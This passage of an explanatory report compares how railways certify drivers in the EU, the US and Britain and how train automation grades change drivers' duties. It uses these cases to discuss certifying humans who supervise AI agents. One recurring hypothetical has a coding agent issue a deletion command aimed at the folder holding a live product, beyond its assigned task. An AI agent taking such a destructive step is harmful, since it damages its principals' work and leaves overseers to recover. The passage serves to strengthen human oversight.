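# Certifying the competence of human supervisors of AI agents, with lessons from train automation

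## What does a supervisor of an automated system do, and what are the grades of train automation?

A supervisor of an automated system directs and watches a machine that does the work itself, and overrides it when necessary. Drivers on automatic metros, airline pilots and power-station operators all do this. Increasingly, so do people who give work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human input. Certifying a supervisor means testing whether a person can do the job and recording the result. Railways have had to work out what to test as trains began to drive themselves, so their experience is a useful precedent for deciding who may oversee an AI agent.

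Supervising an automated system is harder than it looks. Engineers tend to automate the routine parts first, since they can specify those, and leave people the rare and difficult cases. People then get less practice at the work they are there to do.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote the classic account of this problem, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers regard human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but can remove only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, often with little support. In practice, the operator's two remaining duties are to check that the automatic system is working and to step in, or call someone more experienced, when it is not.

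Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which decays without use. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around the target. After watching the automation for long enough, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Operators also usually take over after something has gone wrong, when the work requires more skill than average.

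Knowledge also fades without use. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which they can't do in a classroom. Bainbridge recorded a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their staff had developed as manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment they take over. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone who must take over immediately has to make decisions with little information.

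Monitoring is also difficult for people. Citing Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. And if a company installs a computer because it can process more factors, faster, than a person can, the supervisor cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their human operators.

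The paper is five pages long and reports no experiment. It draws on process plants and flight decks, and does not establish how quickly skill and attention fail in other work, which would have to be measured. Bainbridge also allowed for exceptions. Where alarms are frequent, operators get practice during their normal work. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the equipment can shut itself down and nobody needs to take over in a hurry. Automatic shutdown is usually an option for a train, which can stop, but not for an aircraft in flight.

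The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies the argument to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them. The premise about speed seems to apply well, since an agent can write code faster than its supervisor can read it. Manual control is a weaker parallel, because repairing a file requires knowing what the file is for but doesn't require precisely timed hand movements.

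### The grades of automation

How much of the job is left to people depends on the grade of automation (GoA), which railways number from GoA0 to GoA4. *Railway applications* (2025), the current urban rail standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers GoA1 to GoA4. GoA0 is driving on sight. *Automated metros*, a guide from the international public transport association UITP, gives the example of a tram in street traffic. The table below simplifies the allocation of tasks in *ERTMS/ATO Operational Principles* (2023), published by the ERTMS Users Group (EUG), through which European railways agree common requirements for train control. The GoA0 row follows *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), in which the driver performs every function at GoA0.

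| Grade | Who starts the train | Who drives and stops it | Who watches the track | Who works the doors | Who handles emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0, on sight | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA1, manual with protection | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver or platform staff | Driver and platform staff |
| GoA2, semi-automatic | Driver | Equipment | Driver | Driver, platform staff or equipment | Driver and platform staff, with equipment |
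| GoA3, driverless | Equipment; an attendant may check conditions | Equipment | Equipment | Attendant, platform staff or equipment | Attendant or platform staff, with equipment |
| GoA4, unattended | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment | Equipment, with station and control-room staff |

The last cell differs from EUG, which assigns emergencies at GoA4 to equipment and external systems. MLIT's *鉄道における自動運転技術検討会のとりまとめ* (2022), the findings of a Japanese transport ministry panel on automatic operation, also lists station staff and the control room. The railway therefore still has people on duty when the train is unattended. Japan also has a grade outside the international scale, GoA2.5, at which the train drives itself and an attendant without a driver's licence rides in the front cab and can stop it.

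The biggest change for the person in the cab comes between GoA2 and GoA3, when equipment takes over watching the track. *RailGoerl24* (2025), which presents a set of images for training person-detection software, calls this the most challenging of the driver's tasks to automate. A train without a driver also needs a way to detect that it has hit something, and *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) sets out initial requirements for such a system. Many urban lines avoid much of the difficulty by keeping people off the track. According to MLIT's panel, Japan's automated transit lines have no level crossings and have screens along the platforms. Full automation is common under such conditions, and UITP counted 48 cities with fully automated metro lines by the end of 2020. For main lines, by contrast, EUG's members have agreed requirements only for GoA1 and GoA2, and publish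 those for GoA3 and GoA4 for information while development continues.

A higher grade of automation does not necessarily make the remaining staff's work worse. In *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*, an essay for the European Union Agency for Railways, Niels Brandenburger reports early results in which staff who stepped in remotely at GoA3 or GoA4 had a more balanced workload and less fatigue than drivers at GoA2.

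The same train may run at different grades on different stretches of one line. Its grade can also change when staff take over. Under EUG's principles, if a member of staff starts to drive a GoA3 or GoA4 train, the grade falls to GoA2 where automatic driving is still available and to GoA1 where it is not. If a railway certifies staff by testing them only for the scheduled grade, it has not tested them for the grade they will face when the equipment fails.

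### Automatic operation and automatic protection

Automatic train operation (ATO) starts, drives and stops a train. Automatic train protection enforces signals and speed limits, and brakes the train when the driver or the ATO does not obey them. In Europe, the European Train Control System (ETCS) provides this protection. Under EUG's *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023), ATO may drive only where ETCS guarantees safe movement, and it is not classed as a safety-critical system because any safety function it depends on must be outside it. If a supervisor misses a fault in the ATO, the train should therefore still keep to its speed limit.

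So protection limits the harm a poor supervisor can do, but only for the hazards it covers. ETCS and the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes, cover speed, separation and the route. Neither detects a child on the line, and at GoA2 the driver remains responsible for that hazard. Protection may also be missing when the supervisor is most needed. Brandenburger's list of situations that are hard to automate includes the loss of full ETCS protection, faults that are difficult to diagnose, bad weather and passengers who force the doors.

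An accident near DuPont, in Washington State, shows what can happen without automatic protection. On 18 December 2017, an Amtrak train under manual control, on its first run in passenger service over a new route, derailed from a bridge onto a motorway. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019) reports that three passengers died and 65 people on the train and the road were injured. The engineer (train driver) had entered a curve at more than twice the speed limit, according to Stacia Glenn of The News Tribune. The line had positive train control, the American form of automatic protection, but it had not yet been switched on. According to the board's preliminary findings, reported in Fortune's *Technology Could Have Prevented Deadly Amtrak Derailment, NTSB Says* (2018), the system would have warned the engineer and then applied the brakes.

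An AI agent can also have this kind of protection. If a company's file permissions prevent a coding agent from deleting anything outside one folder, the limit holds whether or not anyone is watching.

### The supervisor's five tasks

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. Sheridan's *Automation* adds diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. Both treat intervention as one step, which is too coarse for deciding what to certify. Stopping a machine, running it by hand and putting it back to work call for different abilities, and railways already separate them. A GoA2.5 attendant, for example, is allowed to stop a train but not to drive it. For certification, it is more useful to divide the supervisor's work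 into five tasks, namely setting up the work, monitoring, interrupting, taking over, and restoring service. Planning and instructing are part of setting up, diagnosis is part of both taking over and restoring service, and learning shows in how well the supervisor sets up the next job.

Setting up a train means preparing the vehicle, entering its data and confirming that it is safe to leave. For a supervisor who asks a coding agent to clear obsolete test files from a software project, setting up means naming the right folder, giving the agent access to only that folder, and making sure that a backup exists. These few minutes of setup strongly affect how much damage results.

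At GoA2, the driver monitors the track ahead and the instruments in the cab. The supervisor of the coding agent reads the commands it proposes or has just run, and must notice the one that points at the parent folder, which holds the live product. No warning appears, and the command looks like the forty harmless ones before it.

Interrupting is the simplest task to describe. The driver sees a car on a level crossing and hits the emergency brake, or the supervisor halts the agent and withdraws its access. But the supervisor needs to know where to stop the machine as well as when, because stopping is not always safe. A train that halts in a tunnel or on a bridge is hard to evacuate, so for one type of GoA2.5 line MLIT's panel has the attendant, on instructions from the control room, enter a command that restarts the train and moves it to a better place. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway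 through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished.

Taking over means doing the work oneself. When the ATO fails, a GoA2 driver drives the train manually. A coding supervisor has to finish the clean-up, but must first find out which files the agent has already removed and why. Bainbridge described the same problem for operators who take over without knowing the state of the process.

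Restoring service comes last and can take longest. A person who is quick to stop a system could still be very bad at restoring it. MLIT's panel sets out three courses for a driverless train after an emergency stop. If automatic driving still works, the control room restarts the train. If only manual driving works, the railway sends out a driver. If the train cannot move, staff lead the passengers off. For the coding agent, the supervisor recovers the deleted files, checks that the product runs, corrects the permissions that allowed the error and decides whether the agent may continue.

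### Competence, qualification, licence, certificate and authority

Employers and regulators use several terms, with different meanings, for a person's fitness to do such work. Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a defined task to a defined standard under working conditions. A person gains a qualification by completing the training, examinations or practice that a rule requires. A licence is a general permission, valid across employers, to do a kind of work. A public authority usually issues it. A certificate records that someone has tested a person and found them competent. In EU rail, the employer keeps the certificate, which covers particular vehicles and lines. Authority to act is the power to start, stop or change what a given system is doing during a given shift.

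The engineer of the Amtrak train that derailed at DuPont in 2017 had held his post since 2013 and was formally qualified to drive the route. Amtrak's policy barred anyone unqualified from it, and he had qualified within the previous two weeks, the investigator in charge explained in Northwest News Network's *NTSB says engineer of derailed Amtrak train had practiced route before* (2017). But he had two nights of training to learn both a new locomotive and the new route, and he drove three runs, according to Northwest News Network's *Deadly 2017 Amtrak wreck could have been prevented, feds conclude*. Only one of those runs was southbound, the direction in which he derailed. He told investigators that he would have refused the train had he felt unqualified. He and his training group knew about the curve and disliked it, but he lost track of where he was before the derailment.

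In its finding of probable cause, the safety board first cited the regional transit authority's failure to make the curve safe in the absence of positive train control, and then the engineer's inadequate training on the territory and the equipment, according to ISHN's *NTSB issues report on deadly Amtrak passenger train derailment*. The engineer was not competent on that route, although he was qualified and authorised.

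Small changes to the engineer's circumstances show how the other terms differ. If Amtrak had suspended him over an unrelated matter, he would have kept his skill on the routes he knew well but lost his authority to use it. On a day off, he held a valid certificate but had no authority over any train. He had no separate public licence, because American railways certify their own engineers under federal rules. In Europe, a driver who changes employer keeps the licence but needs the new company's certificate before driving its trains.

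People can also have authority without tested competence, and supervisors of AI agents often do. An employer puts someone in charge of an agent by giving them access to it and to the code, though nobody has tested whether they would catch a bad deletion. Brandenburger worries about people having responsibility without the power to act, and argues that wherever possible the law should hold people responsible for the actions they themselves carry out.

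## How do railways certify drivers and renew their certificates?

American law lets the railroad decide whether an engineer is qualified for a route, so Amtrak made that decision for the engineer in the DuPont derailment. Public authorities have a larger role in Europe. In the European Union, a public authority licenses the driver before an employer can certify them for particular vehicles and lines. In Britain, the regulator also examines whether the employer has a working system for keeping its staff competent.

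In all of these countries, the employer is mainly responsible for drivers' most local knowledge, such as where the sharp curves are. This is hard to avoid, since the employer has the trains and the instructors. But it means that the company that needs a driver to fill its roster often decides whether that driver is ready.

### The European Union: a public licence and an employer's certificate

The EU's law on train drivers, Directive 2007/59/EC, grew out of a January 2004 agreement between unions and operators on a licence for cross-border drivers. The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF) and the operators' association (CER) describe this history in a December 2022 joint statement.

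To get a licence, a candidate must normally be at least 20, have completed basic schooling, and pass medical, psychological and professional examinations. A doctor checks eyesight, hearing and general health, looking especially for anything that could cause a sudden loss of consciousness. The psychological examination tests abilities such as attention, memory and reaction time, and the professional examination tests general railway knowledge, including the principles of signalling. The licence is valid throughout the EU for ten years, provided the driver passes a medical at least every three years up to the age of 55 and every year after that.

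Candidates for the employer's certificate train in the classroom and in the cab, then take theoretical and practical tests. For the practical test they drive on the real network, and the examiner can use a simulator for situations too rare or too dangerous to stage. Examiners must be recognized by a public authority, and those who test knowledge of the infrastructure must be recognized by the country where the line runs. They can still work for the company that issues the certificate.

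A driver's licence is valid throughout a freight run from Antwerp to Duisburg, but the driver must also learn the rules and signals of each network on the route. CER's *Train Drivers' Directive* (2026), a position paper on the law's revision, objects that the driver needs training in Dutch, French and German for this trip of less than 200 km.

The employer must re-examine a driver's language skills and knowledge of infrastructure and vehicles at least every three years. If a driver has been away from a route for more than a year, the employer must check their knowledge of that route sooner. A driver needs training and an examination on a new type of vehicle or a new line before the employer can add it to the certificate.

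The employer also has to monitor its drivers between checks and act at once if it doubts someone's competence. The public authority can suspend a licence itself, but it has less direct power over a certificate. If it doubts that a driver still meets the certificate's conditions, it asks the employer to investigate or suspend the driver, and the employer has four weeks to report back. The authority can bar the driver from the cab while it waits. It can also have the train stopped if it sees a serious threat to safety.

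### The United States: railroad programmes under federal rules

American railroads certify their engineers under Part 240 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued in 1991, and their conductors under Part 242, which it issued in 2011. A railroad writes a certification programme and submits it to the FRA, which can reject it. FRA inspectors may later audit how the railroad runs the programme, but they do not examine the engineers.

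Before certifying an engineer, the railroad checks the last 36 months of their record as a motorist for drink- and drug-driving, and considers their safety conduct at any previous railroad. It also tests their eyesight, colour vision and hearing against federal thresholds. Part 240 does not require a psychological examination.

Trainees then learn in the classroom, at the controls and on the territory where they will work. A written test covers operating rules, equipment inspection, train handling, federal safety rules and the physical characteristics of the territory. For the practical test, a designated supervisor of locomotive engineers, who normally works for the railroad, watches the candidate drive a train or a simulator. Part 242 also requires a written test for conductors, but no equivalent practical test.

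A certificate lasts for at most 36 months. To renew it, the railroad must repeat the record checks, the eyesight and hearing tests, and the examinations. Between renewals, a supervisor must ride with each engineer or review the train's recorder data at least once a calendar year. The railroad must also give each engineer at least one unannounced test a year. For example, a manager might arrange for a signal to show a restriction and watch from the lineside to see whether the engineer slows down.

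When an engineer drives over unfamiliar main track, the railroad must provide a pilot who knows the territory, with some exceptions for slow or simple movements. If the engineer has never qualified there, the pilot must be a certified engineer. If the engineer's qualification has expired, the pilot can be another person with the necessary knowledge of the territory. Federal rules let each railroad decide how long a conductor can stay away from a territory before having to requalify on it, but the railroad must state that limit in its programme.

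The rules on revocation are much more specific. An engineer can lose the certificate for passing a stop signal, exceeding the speed limit by at least 10 miles per hour, entering a main track without authority or tampering with a safety device. The railroad must suspend the certificate when it receives reliable information about such a violation, and then offer a hearing. It revokes the certificate for 30 days after a first violation and for six months after a second within 24 months. A third violation within 36 months leads to revocation for one year, and a fourth within that period to revocation for three years. For revocations of up to a year that do not involve alcohol or drugs, the railroad can restore the certificate after half the period if the engineer has completed retraining. An engineer can appeal the decision to a review board at the FRA.

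A railroad can impose these penalties only when it knows that someone has done something wrong. An engineer who has never broken a rule may still have forgotten how to handle a brake failure, and only the examinations and the annual review could reveal that.

### Britain: the competence management cycle

Main-line drivers in Britain hold a licence and a certificate under 2010 regulations, which put the EU directive into British law and stayed in force after Britain left the EU. Regulations from 2006 cover a much wider group of staff. They require whoever controls safety-critical work on a railway to make sure that the people doing it have passed an assessment of competence and fitness. The employer must keep an accurate written record for each person and monitor them after the assessment.

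*Developing and maintaining staff competence* (2016), guidance from the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, includes regularity in its definition of competence, so performing well in one test is not enough. It sets out 15 principles in five phases, which together form a competence management system.

Suppose an operator is about to run a new type of train on a hilly branch line. In the first phase, it lists the driver's activities and assesses the risks of each. It might find that a driver who brakes late on a wet descent could overrun the station. The operator then chooses a standard for the task, such as stopping within the platform when the rails are slippery.

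The operator then designs the system, deciding how staff will meet the standard, what training they need, and how assessors will judge them. It also has to plan how to keep the managers who will run the system competent. For example, an assessor who last drove ten years ago may not know what good braking looks like on a new train.

The operator then recruits or selects drivers, trains them and assesses them. Trainees begin under direct supervision, which becomes less direct as their knowledge and experience grow. The operator also rosters drivers only for duties within their assessed competence.

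The fourth phase lasts as long as the driver stays in the job. Managers monitor and reassess performance, update skills when equipment or rules change, deal with substandard work, and keep the records that the law requires. In the last phase, the company audits the whole system and uses what it learns to revisit the first phase. If several drivers have overrun the same platform, for example, the original risk assessment may have been wrong, in which case retraining each driver would not fix the problem. The Office of Rail and Road suggests that companies that already have a competence system start with this review.

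Railways keep checking drivers because even experienced ones can lose competence. The Office of Rail and Road describes learners as first not knowing what they can't do, then doing the work with deliberate effort, and finally doing it almost automatically. At that last stage, they may slip back into incompetence without realising it. A driver who is unaware of the decline won't ask for retraining, so someone else has to notice it.

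The 2016 edition of the guidance put new emphasis on non-technical skills, the habits of attention, communication and decision-making that people need alongside technical knowledge. The EU's psychological examination instead tests a candidate's aptitude for the job, for example by measuring reaction time before training. To assess non-technical skills, an assessor has to observe drivers at work or in a simulator and see, for example, whether a driver with 15 years' experience double-checks an unclear instruction from the signaller.

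British employers also set their own fitness standards, which must suit the risks of the work, and are responsible for ensuring that the doctor who applies them is competent. They remain responsible for contractors too. A company can include contract staff in its own competence system or rely on the contractor's equivalent system, which it must verify.

The 2006 regulations set no general renewal interval. They require the employer to review an assessment without delay when there is reason to doubt someone's competence or fitness, or when the circumstances behind the assessment have changed significantly. A new route or vehicle could be such a change. A withdrawn worker stays off the work until they pass a reassessment. The regulator can take enforcement action against an employer whose system is poor.

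This approach gives British employers more freedom than American ones, and makes the result depend more on how well each company uses it. The Office of Rail and Road says that developing competence makes good performance more predictable, but does not claim that this guarantees safety.

### The revision of the EU directive

The European Commission has been working on a revision of the directive since at least 2022, partly to make it easier for drivers to work across borders. The Commission's plan for high-speed rail promised to simplify driver certification in 2026, according to Global Railway Review's *EU Commission unveils ambitious plan to halve travel times on high-speed rail*.

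The Commission originally planned to go beyond simplifying paperwork and propose replacing the directive with a regulation. A regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each state has to write a directive into its own law. Under the plan, English would become a second language for communication between drivers and infrastructure managers, possibly after a transition of five to ten years. Trackopedia's *EC plans regulation on Train Drivers Directive from 2026* gave the second quarter of 2026 as the date for the proposal.

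That date passed. On 24 June 2026 the Commission told a committee of member states that it was giving priority to another railway law and now hoped to adopt the proposal on drivers before the end of the year, probably in the fourth quarter. This is according to *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), an account of the meeting by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a proposal. The 2007 directive remains the law until new legislation passes.

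Unions and operators agree on several of these issues. In their 2022 statement, ETF and CER opposed turning the directive into a regulation, merging the licence with the certificates, and adopting a single European operating language. They also wanted national safety authorities to keep their supervisory role and get more funding. In a later joint recommendation, announced by ETF, they supported a digital certificate with European, national and company-specific parts.

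ETF and CER disagree about how well a driver must speak the local language. The current requirement is B1, an intermediate level on the European scale. ETF wants it to apply everywhere, while CER wants exceptions for border sections and for countries with several official languages. There, a basic level plus railway vocabulary could be enough, with predefined messages or translation software to help. CER cites Switzerland, which already uses the basic level plus railway vocabulary for national traffic. Predefined messages probably work well for routine instructions, but they are less likely to cover emergencies, such as a driver reporting smoke from the fourth wagon, when a misunderstanding would do the most harm.

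The German rail union EVG warned in *Zugfahren muss sicher bleiben!* (2023) that the changes planned in the revision could make rail travel less safe. But at a meeting on high-speed rail in April 2025, trade unions suggested that the review could improve training standards and make the job more attractive to young people (European Commission, 2025).

The most detailed proposal for the certificate, in CER's paper of April 2026, would divide certification into three parts. The first part would be European and cover what is common to all networks, including medical and psychological requirements. The second would cover the signalling, protection systems and languages of the area where the driver works. For these two parts, people or organisations recognised by a national safety authority would train and examine drivers. The third would cover the company's own procedures, vehicles and routes,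 and the company would train and assess drivers itself.

CER would also change how often employers have to re-examine their drivers. The table compares its proposed minimums with those in the current directive.

| What the employer re-examines | Current directive | CER's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Additional languages | Every three years, or after an absence of more than one year | The same |
| Operating rules | Every three years, or after an absence of more than one year from the route | Every three years |
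| Route knowledge | Every three years, or after an absence of more than one year from the route | Only after an absence of more than three years from the route |
| Vehicle knowledge | Every three years | Every three years, but only if the driver has not driven that series in the meantime |

Under these minimums, a driver who works the same line every week would never be examined on it again. This seems reasonable, since driving a line regularly helps the driver remember where its signals are. The same reasoning is weaker for vehicles, because a person can drive a locomotive for three years without encountering a faulty brake. Regular driving is therefore poor evidence that they still know how to deal with one.

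The change for absences, from one year to three, is harder to defend, and CER gives no evidence that the longer limit is as safe. A driver could stay away from a line for two years and eleven months, and EU law would not require any check on their return. Careful employers would set a stricter limit, but legal minimums are meant for employers who are less careful.

CER would also take route knowledge out of the directive and leave it to each company's safety management system. By route knowledge it means the peculiarities of one line, such as an oddly placed signal or a short braking distance. The certificate would record only infrastructure knowledge, meaning how a network's signalling and protection systems work. The engineer at DuPont lost track of where he was on a particular line, and under CER's scheme a driver's certificate would no longer show whether anyone had tested the driver's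 route knowledge.

CER also wants a central digital register that would let companies and authorities check a driver's documents in real time. But it opposes, on safety grounds, any technical link between the register and the train. Without such a link, a driver whose certificate had lapsed could still start the train, even though the register would show the lapse.

Infrastructure managers, the companies that run the tracks, complain instead that they have few drivers for inspection and maintenance trains that may have to go anywhere on the network. Hardly anyone knows both a specialised track machine and every line it will travel on. The directive allows a second certified driver who knows the line to ride along, but for infrastructure work this applies only to disruptions and urgent maintenance, according to *Revision of Directive 2007/59/EC on the Certification of Train Drivers* (June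 2026), a position paper by EIM, the European association of infrastructure managers.

EIM wants to extend this sharing of competence to all trains that infrastructure managers operate. The machine's operator would hold a driving licence and the vehicle certificate, and someone with the infrastructure certificate would sit beside them. In exceptional cases, that second person could be a "qualified person" with no driving licence. This would be looser than the American rule, which requires an engineer who has never qualified on a territory to have a certified engineer as a pilot.

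EIM argues that the present rules are out of proportion because these trains typically account for less than 1% of the distance trains travel on a network. That figure does not show how risky each trip is. EIM's better argument is that the two people in the cab would together have all the required knowledge. But the person who knows the line has to warn of a curve early enough for the person at the controls to brake. EIM's conditions cover how each person obtains a certificate and who is responsible for the trip, but they include no test of the two working together.

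Another change could come from outside the directive. At the June 2026 meeting, the Commission presented a mandate for the European Union Agency for Railways to review the common methods that railways use to manage safety. Transportstyrelsen reports that competence management is one of the priorities and that the agency may propose either a separate EU method for it or clearer requirements within the existing one. Either proposal could bring EU practice closer to the British cycle, in which the authority inspects the employer's system more than the individual driver.

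### Hours of training or demonstrated competence

CER wants European rules to base licences and certificates on the skills a person has acquired rather than on a compulsory number of training hours. It argues, correctly, that the length of a course is not in itself a sign of its quality. Two trainees can spend the same 200 hours in a cab and finish with very different abilities, and a fixed requirement holds back those who are ready sooner.

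Without a minimum number of hours, though, certification depends entirely on the test, which can sample only a small part of the job. An examiner who rides with a candidate for one afternoon sees one kind of weather and probably no equipment failures. Minimum hours also help keep railways from rushing trainees. CER's members face a growing shortage of drivers, and under its proposal they would decide for themselves when a trainee knows a route well enough.

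DuPont offers some support for both sides. A minimum of, say, ten runs each way would have given the engineer far more practice at the curve than his single southbound run. A good test might also have exposed the problem. An examiner could have asked him to drive the route southbound in the dark and checked whether he started braking for the curve in the right place without a prompt.

For route knowledge, it is probably best to require both driving hours and a test, since people learn a line mainly by driving it and a test can show whether they have learned enough. There is less reason to count hours for operating rules or common vehicle faults, because an examiner can cover those fairly thoroughly with written questions and a simulator.

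### Periodic or continuous assessment

CER also wants to let employers choose between periodic examinations and continuous assessment, in which managers judge drivers from evidence gathered during normal work. It says continuous assessment is the best way for some companies to detect promptly when a driver's knowledge needs updating. National authorities would not take part in the checks but would still supervise the company's competence system.

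Recorder data can reveal problems sooner than periodic examinations. Suppose a driver passes an examination and four months later starts braking late habitually. If an examination every three years were the only check, the habit could last another 32 months. A manager who regularly looks at recorder data might spot it within weeks. Drivers may also take more care with an examiner beside them than they do on an ordinary day.

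But assessing drivers during normal work mostly shows how well they handle normal work. The Office of Rail and Road considers competence most vital when equipment fails or an emergency begins, and a driver may go years without facing either. A driver could have an excellent record under continuous assessment and still have forgotten how to evacuate a train. The employer can check such skills only by staging the situation in a simulator or an exercise, and it needs a schedule to make sure this happens.

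Fixed renewal dates also make neglect easier to see. When Washington's Metrorail fell behind on recertifying its train operators, regulators could count the lapsed certificates. It is much harder for a regulator to show that a company generally pays too little attention to its drivers.

The American rules for engineers combine the two approaches by requiring a full renewal at least every 36 months, plus an observation and an unannounced test every year. The unannounced test is especially useful because it shows how engineers behave when they do not know anyone is watching. However, if an engineer works 200 shifts a year, the required checks may cover only two of them.

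## What happens to the driver's qualification when the train drives itself?

The qualification a person needs on an automatic train depends mostly on who has to drive when the equipment can't. At GoA2 the driver is already in the cab and takes over, so railways keep the full driver's qualification and add new duties. At higher grades a railway can either teach the attendant to drive, or forbid the attendant from driving and send a driver when a train needs one. The table compares Washington's Metrorail, the Japanese transport ministry's 2022 scheme and London's Docklands Light Railway.

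| Grade and railway | Remaining duties on board | Licence or qualification required | Who drives after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA2, Metrorail | Watch the track, work the doors, look after passengers, drive manually in set conditions | Full certification as a train operator, from the employer | The operator on board |
| GoA2.5, Japan | Watch the track, make emergency stops, lead evacuations; on some lines, also work the doors and trigger the departure | No driver's licence, but normally a driver's standard of physical fitness | A driver sent to the train, if it cannot continue automatically |
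| GoA3, Japan | Watch for faults on the train, lead evacuations | No driver's licence | A driver sent to the train, if it cannot continue automatically |
| GoA3, Docklands | Help passengers, check tickets, check the doors | The employer's training and tests, which include manual driving | The attendant, on the control room's authority if the signalling has failed |

The two GoA3 rows differ in their last two columns, although the equipment normally drives the train in both. A regulator therefore cannot determine from a line's grade alone what the line's staff should be able to do.

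### GoA2: the driver keeps the full qualification

Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025) reports that Metrorail opened in 1976 with ATO and switched it off in 2009 after a fatal collision, although ATO turned out not to be a factor. The railway brought ATO back on the Red Line in December 2024, the Green and Yellow lines in May 2025, and the Blue, Orange and Silver lines in June 2025. Its drivers had operated the trains by hand for more than 15 years in between. This was a favourable start, because they were in full practice at driving when they began to supervise the equipment.

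Operators still look after passengers, work the doors and watch the track, according to METRO Magazine's *WMATA launches Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver Lines* (2025). They also drive manually in bad weather, when people are working on the track, and during single tracking, when trains in both directions share one track because the other is out of use. They must switch to manual before reaching the shared section. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which oversees the railway's safety, checked recordings of 39 minutes of single tracking in August 2025. Its *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025) reports that the operators of all five trains that passed through in one direction had switched in time.

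Metrorail operators drive manually as a planned part of their work as well as during breakdowns. This gives them some practice, but how much depends on the weather and the maintenance schedule. An operator might drive by hand for most of a snowy week and hardly at all in a dry month. The practice also takes place in harder conditions than usual, such as on slippery rails.

London Underground expects a similar range of skills. In TfL's *Train Operator job description*, the purpose of the job is to "drive and/or operate trains", and the work includes carrying out emergency procedures and, where possible, fixing defects on the train.

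Automation also gives operators more rules to learn about which mode they may use, and when. Trains' *Metrorail safety commission investigating improper use of automated operating system* (2023) reports that in 2023 a train overran a station under automatic operation while ATO was still switched off across Metrorail, and that the commission found its operator had used ATO several times. Operators also need a controller's permission to use Stop and Proceed, a restricted manual mode, when the train is receiving no speed commands from the signalling. In March 2026 a train passed a red signal near Huntington station, and the preliminary findings in WMSC's *Rail Vehicle Operators Entering Stop and Proceed Mode Inspection* (2026) list the operator's entering this mode without permission as a contributing factor. A driving test could easily miss this kind of error, because an operator may handle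 the train well in a mode they had no authority to select.

Metrorail had six red-signal overruns between January and early April 2026, compared with an average of one a month in 2025, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Protection ATP Cut Out Inspection* (2026). Six events are too few to establish a trend or link it to automatic operation. But Metrorail certifies its own operators, and in February 2024 WMSC ordered it to improve that certification.

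### Metrorail's station overruns

The return of ATO brought a large increase in station overruns, in which a train stops beyond the marker at the end of the platform. The train can hit workers or equipment on the track ahead. In an emergency, passengers may also be unable to get out onto the platform (WMSC, 2026). The Red Line had 133 overruns between ATO's return and late January 2025, 119 of them in automatic mode.

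Metrorail's investigation identified two potential causes: operators pressing the button that cancels the train's programmed stop at the next station, and operators pressing the ATO Stop button. On 31 December 2024 Metrorail introduced a directive advising operators not to press the cancel button, and to press ATO Stop only if the train had lost its programmed stop or was travelling at more than 20 miles per hour at the 150-foot marker. It also updated its ATO course. In February 2025 inspectors visited a class of eight operators unannounced and found that the slides and the teaching matched the directive, according to WMSC's *Automatic Train Operation (ATO) Training Verification Inspection* (2025). The instructors and students said they had received, understood and signed the directive.

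A signature shows that an operator has seen an instruction, but not that they will follow it when a train seems to be entering a station too fast. The directive requires the operator to leave the braking to the equipment, compare the speed with the marker, and step in only above the threshold. Someone who has braked by hand for years may well want to step in earlier. To find out whether the class had worked, Metrorail would have to watch operators at the platform or in a simulator.

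Overruns became less frequent. WTOP's *A warning for Metro about expanding automated train service* put the Red Line total at about 220 by early April, and Trains put it at 273 on 10 June. That works out at about three a day up to late January and fewer than one a day between April and June. Retraining may have contributed, but so may the operators' growing experience and any changes to the equipment.

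Later findings put more of the blame on the equipment. In June 2025 Paul Smith, the commission's director of systems engineering, called the ATO system "very much antiquated technology", and questions about electrical interference remained unresolved. By November, Metrorail had identified the software of its 7000-series railcars as a contributing factor. WMSC's *7000 Series Railcar Software Update Initial Observation Run* (2025) reports 538 overruns across the whole system from January to late October 2025, when trains ran mainly in automatic mode, compared with 111 in the same months of 2024, when operators mainly drove by hand. It also describes a night of tests with adjusted software. On one run the train stopped with an error before it had finished entering the station, and the operator had to restart ATO. On another it stopped partway along the platform, short of the correct marker.

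Metrorail had fewer overruns when automatic train operation started on the Green and Yellow lines than it had on the Red Line, but overruns rose again when the last three lines switched to it. Metrorail now downloads data from each train that overruns to determine whether the railcar, the trackside equipment or the operator was responsible. The problem was still unresolved when the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission published its report on 2025.

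Retraining, the first response, could address only the operators' part of the problem, because it could not correct the railcar software. As conditions for approving ATO on the last three lines, WMSC required Metrorail both to look for gaps in its ATO training, especially for operators, and to disable the cancel button on the 7000-series cars. Disabling a button is more dependable than teaching operators not to press it, because it also works when an operator forgets the training, but a railway can disable only controls that nobody needs.

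### GoA2.5: an attendant who can stop the train but not drive it

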